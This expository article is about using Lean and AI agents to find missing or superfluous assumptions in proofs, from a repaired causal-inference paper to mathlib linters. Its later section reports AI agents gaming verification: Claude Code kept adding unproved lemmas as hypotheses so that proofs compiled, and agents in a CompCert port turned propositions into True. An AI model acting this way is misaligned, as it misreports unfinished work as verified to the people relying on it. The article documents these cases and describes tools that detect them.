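To find the true effect, we average Y(1)/t over all places hit by a storm more severe than t. In the half with walls, the average of W/t is 3/2 for every t. In the other half, T(W) stays close to 1 as t grows, so T(W)/t tends to 0. The effect is the average of 3/2 and 0, which is 3/4.

At t = 1, which includes every storm, the average is still 3/2. It falls to 1.01 at t = 2, 0.80 at t = 10 and 0.755 at t = 100. Exogeneity given X is enough for the ordinary average effect, and the error appears only when we restrict the average to severe storms.

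No other formula could do better under the printed assumptions. Suppose a wall would prevent W everywhere, including in places without one. All the assumptions still hold and the true effect is now 3/2, but the data are the same as before, because nobody observes what a wall would have done where there isn't one. A formula that uses only the data must give the same answer in both cases. The theorem therefore requires a further assumption.

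The simulations in the 2025 paper could not have exposed this gap. In the synthetic data, treatment was random given X, and the same rule produced the outcomes of treated and untreated cases, so the missing condition held. The random errors were also bounded relative to the outcome's scale, and α was below β in every configuration.

### The added conditions

The repair that Tan and colleagues accepted keeps the formula and adds four conditions:

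| Added condition | Where the proof uses it |
|---|---|
| At the same X and U, treated and untreated places have the same average Y(1) and the same average Y(0) | Step 1, to replace the potential outcomes by observed averages |
| At every X, the probability p(X) of treatment is strictly between 0 and 1 | Step 1, since f(X, 1, U) and f(X, 0, U) each need places to average over |
| The size of Y(1) and of Y(0) has a finite average among severe storms | Step 1, since the effect must exist before one can rewrite it |
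| α < β | Steps 3 and 4, where the average of (‖U‖/t)^α must be finite |

The condition on p(X) resembles an "overlap" assumption elsewhere in the 2025 paper, but that assumption concerns the *estimated* probability. The paper notes that clipping the estimate can satisfy it, though clipping doesn't create untreated places where there are none. The third condition rules out cases such as a coin toss that adds or subtracts an amount growing exponentially with ‖U‖. The coin toss doesn't change the average at each severity, but the average over all severe storms no longer exists. The paper states α < β in a later theorem but omits it from Proposition 3.3.

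The reviewer found two more slips in the same proof. At one point the proof states the size factor as α/(β − α), which would be 1/2 in the example above, but its calculation a few lines later gives the correct β/(β − α).

It also exchanges a limit and an average because the averages stay bounded, which is not enough. A variable that equals n with probability 1/n and is otherwise 0 has an average of 1 for every n, although it is almost always 0 when n is large. Here the condition α < β justifies the exchange, because a slightly higher power of ‖U‖/t then has bounded averages too.

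The first condition in the table is stronger than the formula requires, because it has to hold at every severity even though differences in mild storms don't affect the limit. The original exogeneity assumption now looks unnecessary, since Step 1 can use the new condition instead and the later steps don't involve potential outcomes. However, the Lean theorem still has a hypothesis linked to the exogeneity assumption.

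### A missing variance bound and a misprinted estimator

The reviewer traced the five false results to Proposition 3.3 and Lemma A.1. Theorem 3.5 and Lemmas A.2 and A.3 depend on the proposition, but their proofs also contained other errors, so repairing Proposition 3.3 and Lemma A.1 would not have fixed them. The remaining two results are corollaries and only had to be restated.

Lemma A.2 bounds the error in estimating the direction factor from n observations. One term of the bound is t^(β/2)n^(−1/2). About nt^(−β) observations exceed the threshold t, so this term is one over the square root of the number of usable observations, the usual rate for an average. The proof takes this rate from standard theory, where it requires a bounded variance, but the paper's assumptions restrict only the outcome's mean, not its variance.

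For the counterexample, the reviewer chose noise with a finite mean and infinite variance, a symmetric stable distribution of index 3/2. The average of N such values is typically off by about N^(−1/3) instead of N^(−1/2). If β = 3, the paper's rule for choosing the threshold leaves about n^(2/5) usable observations, so the error is of order n^(−2/15), while the paper's bound is of order n^(−1/5). Ignoring constants, these are 0.22 and 0.10 for n = 100,000. The ratio of error to bound grows without limit as n increases, so the probability that the bound holds tends to zero.

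The repaired lemma uses the variance of the truncated noise, which is always finite. It also replaces e(t), the approximation error at severity t, with the largest error at any severity from t upwards, because the lemma averages over all storms at least that severe and the error may not fall steadily as severity increases.

Lemma A.1 concerns the Hill estimator, which estimates 1/β from the k largest values of ‖U‖. The standard version averages the logarithms of the ratios of these values to the (k + 1)th largest. The paper's Algorithm 1 instead uses the ratio of each value to the next largest. The sum of these logarithms depends only on the largest and (k + 1)th largest values, so dividing it by k gives an estimate that shrinks towards 0 as k grows. For k = 100 and an exact power-law tail, the estimate averages about 5% of the correct value. This looks like a misprint, because the proof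 and the description of the experiments use the standard formula.

The proof also had α where β should have been in a density, and its rule for choosing k could require the (n + 1)th largest of n values. The repaired lemma has a slower rate when β < 1.

Lean accepts all seven results in the revised paper, in about 26,000 lines of code. The error rates still rely on a published bound on how quickly the directions settle down in the tail, which the agents did not prove. The Lean code takes this bound as a hypothesis, so it can use the bound without adding an axiom.

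### Ninety-four readings

Besides repairing errors, the agents spelled out 94 interpretations that the paper left implicit. For example, the growth assumption as printed covers every x and u in certain sets but does not mention the treatment d or the severity t. The letter d also stands for the dimension of U, and the symbol for the set of directions usually means a round sphere, but the paper measures size by a sum. The agents took the assumption's inequality to hold for both treatments and every severity, uniformly over the covariates and over the non-negative directions whose components sum to 1.

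While writing the Lean statements, the agents raised four more questions that only the authors could answer. One was whether the overlap assumption allows a different constant for each sample size or requires one constant for all of them, which is the same kind of ambiguity as in Cauchy's theorem.

*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) proves that no algorithm can correctly resolve such ambiguities in every mathematical text, though an author can resolve those in one paper by explaining what was meant.

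### Which repair an author wants

The conditions in the table are one way to make Proposition 3.3 true. Another is to assume that, given X, the treatment is independent of Y(1), Y(0) and U taken together. This assumption is stronger than equal averages at every severity, but the designers of an experiment can guarantee it by drawing lots among places with the same X, provided that the treatment doesn't affect the storms. Nobody can check directly whether the averages are equal, because they involve outcomes that nobody observes. Someone analysing a randomized trial may well prefer the stronger assumption.

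An author who wants to evaluate existing walls could instead limit the conclusion to the places that have them. In the counterexample, 3/2 is the correct effect for those places. This narrower claim requires the new exogeneity condition only for Y(0), and a reweighting if the share of places with walls varies with X.

Tan and colleagues faced a similar choice with Lemma A.2. They could have kept the printed rate by assuming a bounded variance, but they accepted a weaker bound that covers more kinds of noise. That is reasonable in a paper about extremes, though someone who needed the fast rate might have chosen differently. Tan and colleagues warn that the repair with the smallest logical change may lose the part of a result that its author cares about most. The tool has a fully automatic mode, in which authors review the decisions afterwards, but Tan and colleagues recommend it only for a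 first pass.

### Evidence from three papers

Of the other two papers, one was on optimal transport, and the agents proved all twelve of its results in Lean as printed. The second was on neural causal models, and 15 of its 29 results needed some revision. The agents proved 20 of the 29 and refuted two that could not be repaired, neither of them a main result. They neither proved nor refuted the other seven. The second paper is probably Tan, Blanchet and Syrgkanis (2024), *Partial Identification Using Neural Causal Models with Continuous Treatment*, which includes a counterexample showing that its method can fail without one of its conditions.

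Altogether, 20 of 48 results needed revision. This is not an estimate of the error rate in the literature, or even in causal inference, because the tool's makers wrote and chose all three papers, and one false proposition can force revisions to several results that depend on it. The people who judged the findings and accepted the repairs had also built the tool, so the trial doesn't show how well it would work for other authors. These doubts don't affect the counterexample to Proposition 3.3, which anyone can check with pen and paper.

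Other papers give a little evidence that AI reviewers find real errors. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, had AI check a few dozen published papers in areas that interest him. It flagged mistakes in five, including one of his own, and he confirmed all five. The number of mistakes it missed in the others is unknown. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, report that their system found errors in published papers and that the original authors confirmed them.

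Google DeepMind has tried similar work on a much larger scale, without the authors' involvement. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI*, its collection contained 27,939 papers in early December 2026. *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports that 1,109 of them, about 4%, have an entry for refuted key results. The notice on Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* warns that people still have to verify the formal statements and the remarks about the papers. Radar Digital adds that a discrepancy may come from an unstated convention or a mistranslation.

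In one of the 1,109 papers, on Bayesian learning, several theorems assume without saying so that a loss function reaches its minimum. The AI gave a counterexample, a curve that falls towards 0 but never reaches it, and supplied the missing condition and a corrected proof. The authors may have overlooked the condition or thought it too obvious to state. They could say which, but the collection's records list authors as "not-contacted".

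## Mathlib: searching a proof library for assumptions stronger than needed

Tan and colleagues had to add conditions to Proposition 3.3 to make it true. A theorem can also assume more than its proof uses. Such a theorem is still true, but nobody can apply it to cases that lack the extra assumption. This matters most in a library, because people cite its theorems in projects the original contributors did not have in mind. Mathlib, the community library for Lean, contained more than 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions in September 2026, according to *When Does Structured Knowledge Help Neural Theorem Proving?* (2026).

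An assumption that a proof never mentions is easy to find. Mathlib uses dozens of *linters*, programs that check code for common faults, and one of them warns about unused variables and hypotheses. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) says that this linter catches "free" generalizations, where a hypothesis that seemed necessary turns out to be superfluous. Agnew (2022), in *checking a proof uses all its assumptions*, asked for something harder. If someone proves a theorem about groups without using inverses, the theorem also holds for monoids, which are like groups but need not have inverses, and Agnew asked whether a program could notice this. The unused-hypothesis linter can't, because the proof does use part of the assumption "G is a group".

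### Assumptions that come in bundles

"G is a group" is an example of a *type class*, a named bundle of operations and laws. These are some of the classes for number systems:

| Class | What it provides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semiring | Addition and multiplication, with 0 and 1 | Natural numbers |
| Ring | Also subtraction | 2 × 2 matrices |
| Commutative ring | A ring in which ab = ba | Integers |
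| Division ring | A ring in which one can divide by anything except 0 | Quaternions |
| Field | A division ring in which ab = ba | Rational numbers |

Every field is a commutative ring, so a lemma about commutative rings also applies to fields. Lean makes such conversions automatically, so someone who states (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b² for a field K can cite lemmas about rings throughout without noticing that the proof never uses division.

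### Reading the finished proof

Alex Best wrote a program that finds such cases. Best (2022), in *Automatically Generalizing Theorems Using Typeclasses*, relies on the fact that Lean's automatic conversions are invisible to the author but appear in the proof term, the explicit derivation that the kernel checks. Wherever a lemma about rings receives a field, the term contains the whole chain of conversions from field to ring. The program works as follows:

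1. It builds a graph of all the classes in the library and the conversions between them.
2. For each class that a theorem assumes, it finds every chain of conversions that starts from this class, in the statement or in the proof.
3. It records the class at the far end of each chain, which is the one that the cited lemma requires.
4. It groups the recorded classes that share data, such as a multiplication, and for each group proposes the weakest class that provides everything in it.

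One of Best's examples is the rule (ab)⁻¹ = a⁻¹b⁻¹, stated for ordered commutative groups. The proof first uses (ab)⁻¹ = b⁻¹a⁻¹, which holds in any group, and then swaps the factors, which requires a commutative semigroup (a set with an associative and commutative multiplication). Neither step uses the order. But the program can't propose "G is a group and G is a commutative semigroup", because each class would bring its own multiplication and nothing would make the two equal. The weakest single class that provides both is the commutative group.

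The right answer is harder to see in the theorem that two fields K and L have the same *characteristic* if there is a *ring homomorphism* f from K to L. The characteristic of a field is the smallest positive number of 1s that add up to 0, or 0 if there is no such number. A ring homomorphism is a map that preserves sums, products, 0 and 1.

Since f takes a sum of n 1s in K to a sum of n 1s in L, the theorem follows once f is *injective*, meaning that it never takes different elements to the same one. The proof cites a lemma for this, and only this lemma needs much from K and L. Suppose that a ≠ b but f(a) = f(b), and let d = a − b. Then

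f(d) = f(a) + f(−b) = f(b) + f(−b) = f(0) = 0,

so 1 = f(1) = f(d)f(1/d) = 0 in L. This is impossible if 0 and 1 differ in L. The argument subtracts and divides only in K, and it never changes the order of a product. So K can be any division ring and L any semiring that is *nontrivial*, which means that it has more than one element.

Here the program should keep the two conditions on L, "nontrivial" and "semiring", separate. At the time, the weakest class in mathlib that provided both was the domain, which also has subtraction. Assuming the two conditions separately is safe because they share only the fact that L is not empty, so there is no risk of giving L two different multiplications.

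Best ran the program once over mathlib, which then had about 80,000 declarations, and got 2,877 suggestions. These are some of the common ones:

| Class assumed | Class that was enough | Number of times |
|---|---|---|
| Commutative additive group | Commutative additive monoid | 96 |
| Ring | Semiring | 55 |
| Commutative ring | Commutative semiring | 42 |
| Commutative ring | Ring | 40 |
| Field | Division ring | 23 |
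| Field | Commutative ring | 12 |

Some suggestions were wrong or not very useful. A single pass also misses some weakenings, because a theorem may become generalizable only after someone generalizes the theorems it cites. Adding new classes to the library makes more weakenings possible too. For example, Mathlib gained rings without a 1 and rings without associativity only in March 2021, after contributors had added several thousand results about ordinary rings.

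In August 2022, after Agnew's question, Riccardo Brasca ran the program again, which took about three days on a 16-core computer. One suggestion was to replace ordered commutative semirings with linearly ordered semifields, a stronger assumption, and Best suspected that a fault in the graph of classes was the cause. Other suggestions were sound enough for another contributor to turn them into three proposed changes to mathlib.

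### Conditions that exclude only an edge case

Best's program looks for assumptions that the proof does not use. A proof can also use an assumption that the theorem doesn't need. To find such assumptions, mathlib's contributors used a different linter. According to Mathlib's *Remove numerous edge cases from lemmas*, it looked for conditions such as n ≠ 0, 0 < n or "R is nontrivial" in lemmas that are easy to prove without them.

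Someone might prove that 0/n = 0 for n ≠ 0 by multiplying both sides by n and cancelling, which requires the condition n ≠ 0. But Lean defines division by zero to give 0, so the rule also holds for n = 0. One can prove that case separately and delete the condition.

The only case this adds is uninteresting, but including it saves work. Otherwise, everyone who cites the lemma would have to prove n ≠ 0 first or add the condition to their own theorem. Best makes the same point about seven suggestions to replace "integral domain" with "commutative ring without zero divisors". The only additional ring this allows is the one whose sole element is 0.

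### Weakening the statement and checking again

One brute-force method is to weaken the classes in a theorem's statement and run the same proof script again. Best thought this too slow for a large library, but Vlad Tsyrklevich tried it on all of mathlib. *Elab to generalize type classes for theorems* (Tsyrklevich, 2025) describes a program that replaces a class with a more general one and tests whether Lean still accepts the theorem. Rerunning the script can find weakenings that the old proof term doesn't show, because a tactic may find a different proof under the weaker assumption. The most common changes included replacing commutative ring with ring (37 times) and field with division ring (24 times).

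Tsyrklevich then proposed about 350 of the changes to mathlib. In a continuation of the discussion that Wieser (2025) opened under the same title, he went through 30 of them that had triggered the linter for unused arguments. In 20 of the 30, weakening one assumption had made another superfluous, as hoped. In eight, the program had weakened nothing, because Lean lets authors declare assumptions once for a whole stretch of a file, and Lean still used the original assumption from there after the program replaced it in the theorem. In the other two, Lean derived the missing assumption from what remained. So even when Lean accepts an edited theorem, one has to check that the new statement assumes less. Tsyrklevich changed his program to reject cases like the eight.

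The linter in Gerbscheid's *Linter for generalizing type class hypotheses* (2025) goes back to examining the proof term. It tests whether an assumption occurs only inside one expression, such as "the ring structure of this field". If so, it replaces that expression with a new variable and checks that the proof is still valid. This found about 2,500 results in mathlib, or 2,092 in a later version, roughly three times as many as Tsyrklevich's method. But the linter moves only one step at a time, so it may stop at a class that is still stronger than necessary.

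AutoGeneralization, a Lean package, combines several of these ideas. Its first version came out on 26 July 2026, according to its entry in Reservoir, the index of Lean packages (*AutoGeneralization*, 2026). Given a theorem's name, it proposes weaker classes, and Lean's kernel checks each resulting theorem. A second command repeats this until nothing changes. One of Reservoir's examples is the theorem that, in the dictionary order on pairs, (x₁, x₂) ≤ (y₁, y₂) exactly when x₁ < y₁, or x₁ = y₁ and x₂ ≤ y₂. The original version assumes a *preorder*, which has laws such as "a ≤ b and b ≤ c imply a ≤ c". The package replaces this assumption with two relations, < and ≤, that need not obey any laws, because the theorem does little more than restate the definition of the order on pairs.

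When Lang (2025) asked in *linter to generalize theorems* why mathlib's maintainers don't apply all of the many correct suggestions, Gerbscheid answered that contributors had deliberately left most of the 2,000 or so theorems as they were. If a lemma exists only to prove one theorem, weakening its assumptions is pointless unless the theorem's can be weakened too. More general classes also make Lean slower, since it has to search further for the structure that a lemma requires. And sometimes the weaker condition is clumsier, as when "the order has no largest element" becomes "the reversed order has no smallest element".

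### Moving an assumption into the logic

The assumption `Decidable P` provides a procedure for determining whether P is true. Some theorems need it in their statements. For example, a statement about the entries of a finite list that satisfy a condition may need a procedure for testing each entry. A proof can usually use the law of excluded middle instead, which says that P is either true or false.

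Murrills therefore wrote a linter that examines only the statement (*Unused Decidable Instances linter*, 2025). If nothing else in the statement depends on the `Decidable` assumption, the linter suggests deleting it and using classical logic in the proof. An earlier linter by Yury Kudryashov had already led to a large clean-up, so Murrills had only 37 violations left to fix. Lean's documentation now includes the linter.

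Deleting the hypothesis doesn't make the proof depend on less, because the proof then uses excluded middle instead. This makes no difference to most of mathlib, whose proofs use classical logic anyway. Murrills exempted theorems whose purpose is to avoid classical logic. Whether the assumption is superfluous therefore depends on what one takes for granted, as with the two circle axioms in Euclid.

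In *Unused Fact in type linter*, Mehta (2025) asked for a similar check on `Fact`, which packages an ordinary condition such as "p is prime" as a type class. A trial flagged 110 files, or 88 after some exemptions. In these cases the condition stays in the theorem and only its form changes. Another Mathlib linter, which checks for overlapping assumptions, also warns about some conditions that Lean can derive from others in the same theorem.

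### Replacing a number with a variable

A theorem can also assume more than it needs by being stated for a specific constant. For example, a theorem about the number 17 may hold for all primes, and a linter that checks type classes would not detect this. *Automatically Generalizing Proofs and Statements* (Gandhi, Tadipatri and Gowers, 2025) presents a Lean tactic for such cases, which takes a theorem, its proof and a constant, and determines which properties of the constant the proof uses.

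Consider the theorem that 17 + √17 is irrational. The proof says that √17 is irrational because 17 is prime, that 17 is rational because it is an integer, and that the sum of an irrational and a rational number is irrational. The tactic proceeds roughly like this:

1. It replaces each occurrence of 17 with its own placeholder.
2. Where the proof cites a fact about 17, here that 17 is prime, it turns the fact into a hypothesis about a placeholder.
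3. If the new proof no longer fits together because another constant depends on 17, it replaces that constant as well.
4. It has Lean check the types, which forces two placeholders to be equal wherever the proof needs them to be. The number under the root has to be the number that is prime, but the number outside the root can differ.
5. It turns the remaining placeholders into variables and reads off the theorem that the new proof establishes.

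The result is that n + √p is irrational for every natural number n and every prime p. This algorithm builds on one that Olivier Pons published in 2000, which would have replaced every 17 with the same variable and shown only that p + √p is irrational.

Step 3 does nothing here, but it matters for the theorem that the union of two 2-element sets has at most 4 elements. The 4 comes from adding the two 2s, so when the tactic replaces the 2s with m and n, it also replaces the 4 with m + n.

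Since Lean checks the new proof, the tactic never returns a false theorem. How general the theorem is depends on the proof one starts from, which Gandhi and colleagues illustrate with the irrationality of √2:

| What the proof uses about 2 | Condition on m for √m to be irrational |
|---|---|
| Every number that is not a multiple of 2 has the form 2r − 1 | m = 2 |
| 2 is prime | m is prime |
| If a² is a multiple of 2, so is a | m > 1 and no square above 1 divides m |
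| 2 occurs an even number of times in the factorization of a², and an odd number of times in that of 2b² | m is not a perfect square |

In the first row, a mechanical generalization would require every number that isn't a multiple of m to have the form mr − 1, which is true only for m = 2. The second row covers 3 but not 6, the third covers 6 but not 12, and the fourth covers 12. No proof can cover more numbers than the fourth, since the square root of a perfect square is a whole number.

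(The table shows what an ideal tool could extract. The current tactic doesn't handle every such proof.)

Calculations can also hide the use of a constant. For example, if a proof shows that 2 × 3 is even by using the fact that twice any number is even, the tactic can replace the 3 with a variable. But if Lean calculates that 2 × 3 is 6 and the proof then uses the fact that 6 is even, the proof term contains no 3 to replace.

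Gandhi and colleagues doubt that such tools will help much with mathlib, where contributors already try to state results as generally as possible. They have in mind the search for new proofs, where mathematicians often prove a special case and then ask what made it work.

### Weaker assumptions that add no new cases

The commonest suggestion in both Best's and Tsyrklevich's results is often worthless. A *module* M over a ring R is a set whose elements one can add together and multiply by elements of R, as one can multiply vectors by numbers. Mathlib usually states that M is a commutative group under addition, and the tools propose a commutative monoid, which need not have negatives. But Kevin Buzzard pointed out in the discussion that M then has negatives anyway. Since R is a ring it contains −1, and

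m + (−1)m = (1 + (−1))m = 0m = 0,

so (−1)m is the negative of m. The new theorem covers exactly the same modules, and Lean now has more trouble finding their negatives. The change is useful only if R can be weakened to a semiring at the same time. The natural numbers, for instance, are a module over themselves and have no negatives. Tsyrklevich left all replacements of this kind out of his 350.

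He met the same problem in topology. His program replaced the Hausdorff condition, under which any two points have neighbourhoods that don't overlap, with a weaker condition called T0, but for a topological ring T0 implies the Hausdorff condition.

An example from Gandhi and colleagues, which generalizes the theorem that a + b = a + c implies b = c for integers, also has this feature. Without being given the definition of a group, their tactic finds that the proof needs only an associative operation with a left identity (an e with ea = a) and left inverses. These conditions look weaker than the usual group axioms, which require the identity and inverses to work on both sides, but a standard algebra exercise shows that the two sets of conditions are equivalent.

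### Weakenings the tools miss

Best notes that automation makes it easy to write a proof that assumes more than the theorem needs. Lean's tactic `ring`, for example, proves identities in commutative semirings and commutative rings. It can prove 2a = a + a, which is true in every ring, but the resulting proof term uses lemmas about commutative structures. A program that reads the term will therefore report that the theorem requires commutativity.

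These tools analyse one proof, and a different proof may need weaker assumptions. Best calls "division ring" and "nontrivial semiring" the weakest possible classes for the proof of the theorem on characteristics. But the theorem also holds when K consists of the 2 × 2 matrices over a field, which do not form a division ring because many nonzero matrices have no inverse. The multiples of the identity matrix form a field with the same characteristic as the full set of matrices, so applying the original theorem to the homomorphism restricted to these multiples proves this case.

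### A market maker without path independence

The authors of a new theorem can also use Lean to discover which assumptions they need. An *automated market maker* is a program on a blockchain that holds reserves of two tokens, x units of one and y of the other, and lets people swap one token for the other. Assmann and Degenbaev (2026), in *From Swap Axioms to Weighted Geometric Means*, ignore fees and make three assumptions:

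- *Validity invariance*: a swap never takes the market maker from a valid state (both reserves positive) to an invalid one, or the other way round.
- *Pareto efficiency*: no series of swaps leads between two valid states one of which has more of one token and at least as much of the other.
- *Unit invariance*: measuring the tokens in different units does not change how the market maker works.

They prove that the states reachable from any valid state then form a curve xʷy¹⁻ʷ = k, where w lies between 0 and 1 and is the same for all curves. Setting w = ½ gives the rule that xy stays constant, which the Uniswap exchange made popular.

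The proof takes logarithms of both reserves, which turns a change of units into a shift of the plane. Unit invariance then implies that the points reachable from (0, 0) are closed under addition and subtraction. Pareto efficiency implies that these points lie on a falling curve, and validity invariance implies that the curve has a point for every value of log x. Only a straight line meets all these conditions, and converting back from logarithms gives the formula.

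An earlier version also assumed a form of *path independence*, which the main theorem turned out not to need. Assmann and Degenbaev write that it is easy on paper to keep an assumption because an earlier proof used it or because it feels natural. In Lean, they could delete the assumption and see at once which later steps broke.

They don't spell out the deleted assumption, path independence. It usually means that swapping an amount in two parts has the same result as swapping it all at once. If that is what they had assumed, it follows from the other assumptions and is superfluous in the same sense as Euclid's Postulate 4. Both ways of swapping start from the same state and add the same total to x, so they end at valid states with equal x. If the values of y differed, one state would have more of the second token and the same amount of the first, which Pareto efficiency rules out.

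We can shorten the list further with an argument that is not in the paper. The printed proof uses the part of validity invariance that stops invalid states from becoming valid, but the theorem doesn't need it. Without that part, the proof still works for series of swaps that pass only through valid states, and it gives the same curves. A series that passes through an invalid state could at most connect two of these curves. But any two of them contain states with the same x and different y, so connecting them would violate Pareto efficiency.

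Unit invariance, however, can't be dropped. If a market maker keeps xeˣy constant, each of its curves falls steadily and has one point for every positive x and one for every positive y. The other two assumptions can therefore hold, but the curves don't have the form xʷy¹⁻ʷ = k.

### Mathlib's counterexamples

That market maker is a counter-model, and mathlib includes a collection of such examples with machine-checked proofs. They give evidence that a hypothesis is necessary, which the linters cannot do.

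Mathlib's *Counterexamples.MonicNonRegular* concerns polynomials whose leading coefficient is 1. Over a ring, multiplying by such a polynomial never takes two different polynomials to the same one. To show that "ring" cannot become "semiring" here, the file uses the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3, with every larger result cut down to 3. Then

(X + 2)(X + 2) = X² + 4X + 4 = X² + 3X + 3,

(X + 2)(X + 3) = X² + 5X + 6 = X² + 3X + 3.

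So multiplying X + 2 and X + 3 by X + 2 gives the same polynomial. Over a ring, we could subtract one equation from the other and get a contradiction, but these four numbers have no subtraction.

Mathlib's *Counterexamples.DirectSumIsInternal* shows that another theorem needs its assumption "ring". The theorem says that if two submodules (smaller modules inside a module) over a ring have only 0 in common and together generate the whole module, then every element is the sum of one element from each in exactly one way. This fails for the integers as a module over the natural numbers. The integers from 0 upwards form one submodule and those from 0 downwards form another. They have only 0 in common and together generate all the integers, but 0 is both 0 + 0 and 1 + (−1).

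A counterexample may also show that just one part of an assumption is necessary. Mathlib's *Counterexamples.HomogeneousPrimeNotPrime* is about rings in which certain elements, called *homogeneous*, have a grade, as the terms of a polynomial have a degree. An ideal (a set of elements closed under addition and under multiplication by anything in the ring) is *prime* if it is not the whole ring and a product lies in it only when at least one of the factors does. Mathlib's theorem says that when testing whether an ideal generated by homogeneous elements is prime, one need only consider products of homogeneous elements. The theorem assumes that the grades are linearly ordered and that their addition allows cancellation, so a + c = b + c implies a = b.

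The counterexample has two grades, 0 and 1, and every sum except 0 + 0 is 1. Cancellation fails because 0 + 1 = 1 + 1. The ring consists of pairs of integers modulo 4, where pairs (a, a) have grade 0 and pairs (0, b) have grade 1. The ideal consists of the pairs with both entries even. It passes the test for homogeneous elements but is not prime, since it contains the product (2, 1) · (1, 2) = (2, 2) but neither factor. The theorem therefore needs cancellation, although according to the file's introduction the full assumption may still be stronger than necessary.

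## AI agents that add hypotheses, and tests that remove them

Most of mathlib's superfluous assumptions are there because a contributor stated a theorem for a familiar structure. An AI agent may instead add an assumption because it can't prove a lemma. It makes the lemma a hypothesis of the theorem, and the code then compiles. A researcher who checked the natural latents proof had seen AI systems do this, and *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (Ilin, 2026) documents a case day by day.

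### From 42 hypotheses to 12

Ilin's theorem is about a plasma (a gas of charged particles) in a box whose opposite faces are joined, so that it has no walls. The Vlasov–Maxwell–Landau equations describe how the particles collide and how they move under electric and magnetic fields. According to the theorem, in every smooth steady state the particles' velocities follow the same bell-shaped distribution (a *Maxwellian*) everywhere, the electric field is zero, and the magnetic field is constant.

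Google's Gemini DeepThink wrote a proof in ordinary language on 28 February 2026, and over the next ten days Anthropic's Claude Code turned it into about 10,000 lines of Lean. Ilin, a mathematician at the University of Washington, wrote no code, but he spent about 50 hours supervising and read the key definitions and statements himself.

On 2 March Ilin complained that Claude Code kept "adding hypotheses that are actually lemmas to be proven". He complained again on 3 March, but by 4 March the main theorem had 42 hypotheses, and the code still compiled. Ilin calls this *hypothesis creep* and considers it Claude Code's most persistent failure. He added a rule to the project's instructions telling Claude Code to mark an unproved lemma with the placeholder `sorry` instead of making it a hypothesis. Lean warns about every `sorry` but not about added hypotheses.

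Claude Code then derived some of the hypotheses inside the proof, such as the continuity of the particle density. It also grouped 15 others in a single structure, `VelocityDecayConditions`, which shortened the list without removing any assumption. On 7 March the general version of the theorem had no `sorry` left, although it still assumed everything in that structure. The next day Claude Code began proving the structure's 17 conditions for particles that interact by Coulomb's law, and the number of `sorry`s rose from 0 to 35. This was the hardest part of the project and took about 4,000 lines. By the end of 9 March the number was back to zero, and the conditions no longer appeared in the theorem.

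Twelve hypotheses remain. Two require constants to be positive, one requires the particle density to be positive, three require smoothness, one requires the density to fall off quickly at high velocities, one limits how steeply the density changes with velocity, and four are the equations themselves. Ilin notes that the limit on steepness does not follow from the fall-off condition, so the proof does use that limit. But only a steady state that violates both the limit and the conclusion would show that the theorem requires it.

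### A proof that assumes its conclusion

Lean accepts this theorem:

```
theorem wrong (h : 2 + 2 = 5) :
    2 + 2 = 5 := h
```

The proof takes the hypothesis `h` and returns it. The kernel correctly accepts this, because the theorem states only that if 2 + 2 = 5, then 2 + 2 = 5. Mathlib's linter for unused hypotheses would not flag it, since the proof uses `h`.

In a long project, the agent usually assumes an intermediate lemma rather than the conclusion itself. If the lemma is true, someone can prove it later and delete the hypothesis, but a false lemma makes the theorem vacuous because nothing satisfies its hypotheses. Ilin's project ran that risk, since 28 of 220 submissions to Aristotle, an automated prover, turned out to be false, some because a condition was missing. Claude Code also found false hypotheses when Ilin had it review its own work as a hostile referee.

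An agent can also weaken the conclusion. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how coding agents ported CompCert, a verified C compiler, from Rocq to Lean in six weeks. The first full audit found 1,091 propositions that had become `True`, which is trivial to prove.

In *Hypothesis-Disciplined Multi-Agent Automated Formalization of Asymptotic Statistical Theory*, Wei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) call the addition of unproved lemmas *hypothesis laundering*. In their system, an auditing agent compares every hypothesis of a main theorem with van der Vaart's textbook *Asymptotic Statistics*. A hypothesis may stay if the book states or implies it, or if encoding the mathematics in Lean requires it. When another agent gets stuck and asks for an extra assumption, the auditor must classify the request before work on that lemma continues.

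This works well as long as the book is right. An agent that formalized Cauchy's 1821 theorem would have to assume uniform convergence, which Cauchy doesn't mention. Under the auditor's rules, that necessary repair would look like an unsupported assumption, and someone who knows the mathematics would have to recognize that the theorem needs it.

### Dropping a hypothesis

Che, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ProofPatch*, present a tool that tests the statement of a theorem. It makes a small change to the statement and has Lean examine the result. Three tests run automatically on every statement:

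- drop each hypothesis in turn,
- replace the conclusion by `False`,
- search for a counterexample to the statement as written.

Take the theorem that a − b + b = a for natural numbers a and b with b ≤ a. The tool drops b ≤ a and goes through four steps:

1. It runs the original proof on the new statement, and the proof fails.
2. It tries nine automatic provers, and none succeeds.
3. It tries to prove the negation of the new statement with a decision procedure, which fails too.
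4. It tests random values and finds a = 0, b = 1.

Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 0 − 1 is 0. Then 0 − 1 + 1 is 1, but a is 0, so the theorem needs its hypothesis. The test takes 0.4 seconds. The tool labels the result a "counterexample candidate" because the kernel has not checked it, but the arithmetic here is easy to check by hand.

For this theorem, we can go further than the tool and show that no hypothesis weaker than b ≤ a is enough. With Lean's subtraction, a − b + b is always the larger of a and b, so it equals a exactly when b ≤ a. This is a reversal, because the conclusion implies the hypothesis.

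Other theorems in the paper give different results. Two of them use the function clamp(lo, hi, x) = max(lo, min(hi, x)), which moves x into the interval from lo to hi.

| Theorem | Hypothesis dropped | Result |
|---|---|---|
| clamp(lo, hi, x) ≤ hi | lo ≤ hi | False for lo = 1, hi = 0, x = 1 |
| lo ≤ clamp(lo, hi, x) | lo ≤ hi | The original proof still works |
| n ≤ n² for natural n | 0 ≤ n | The original proof fails, but an automatic prover finds another |

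The last row shows the difference between an assumption that a proof uses and one that the theorem needs. When the original proof fails and the tool finds neither a new proof nor a counterexample, it reports that the proof is sensitive to the hypothesis but that the theorem may not need it.

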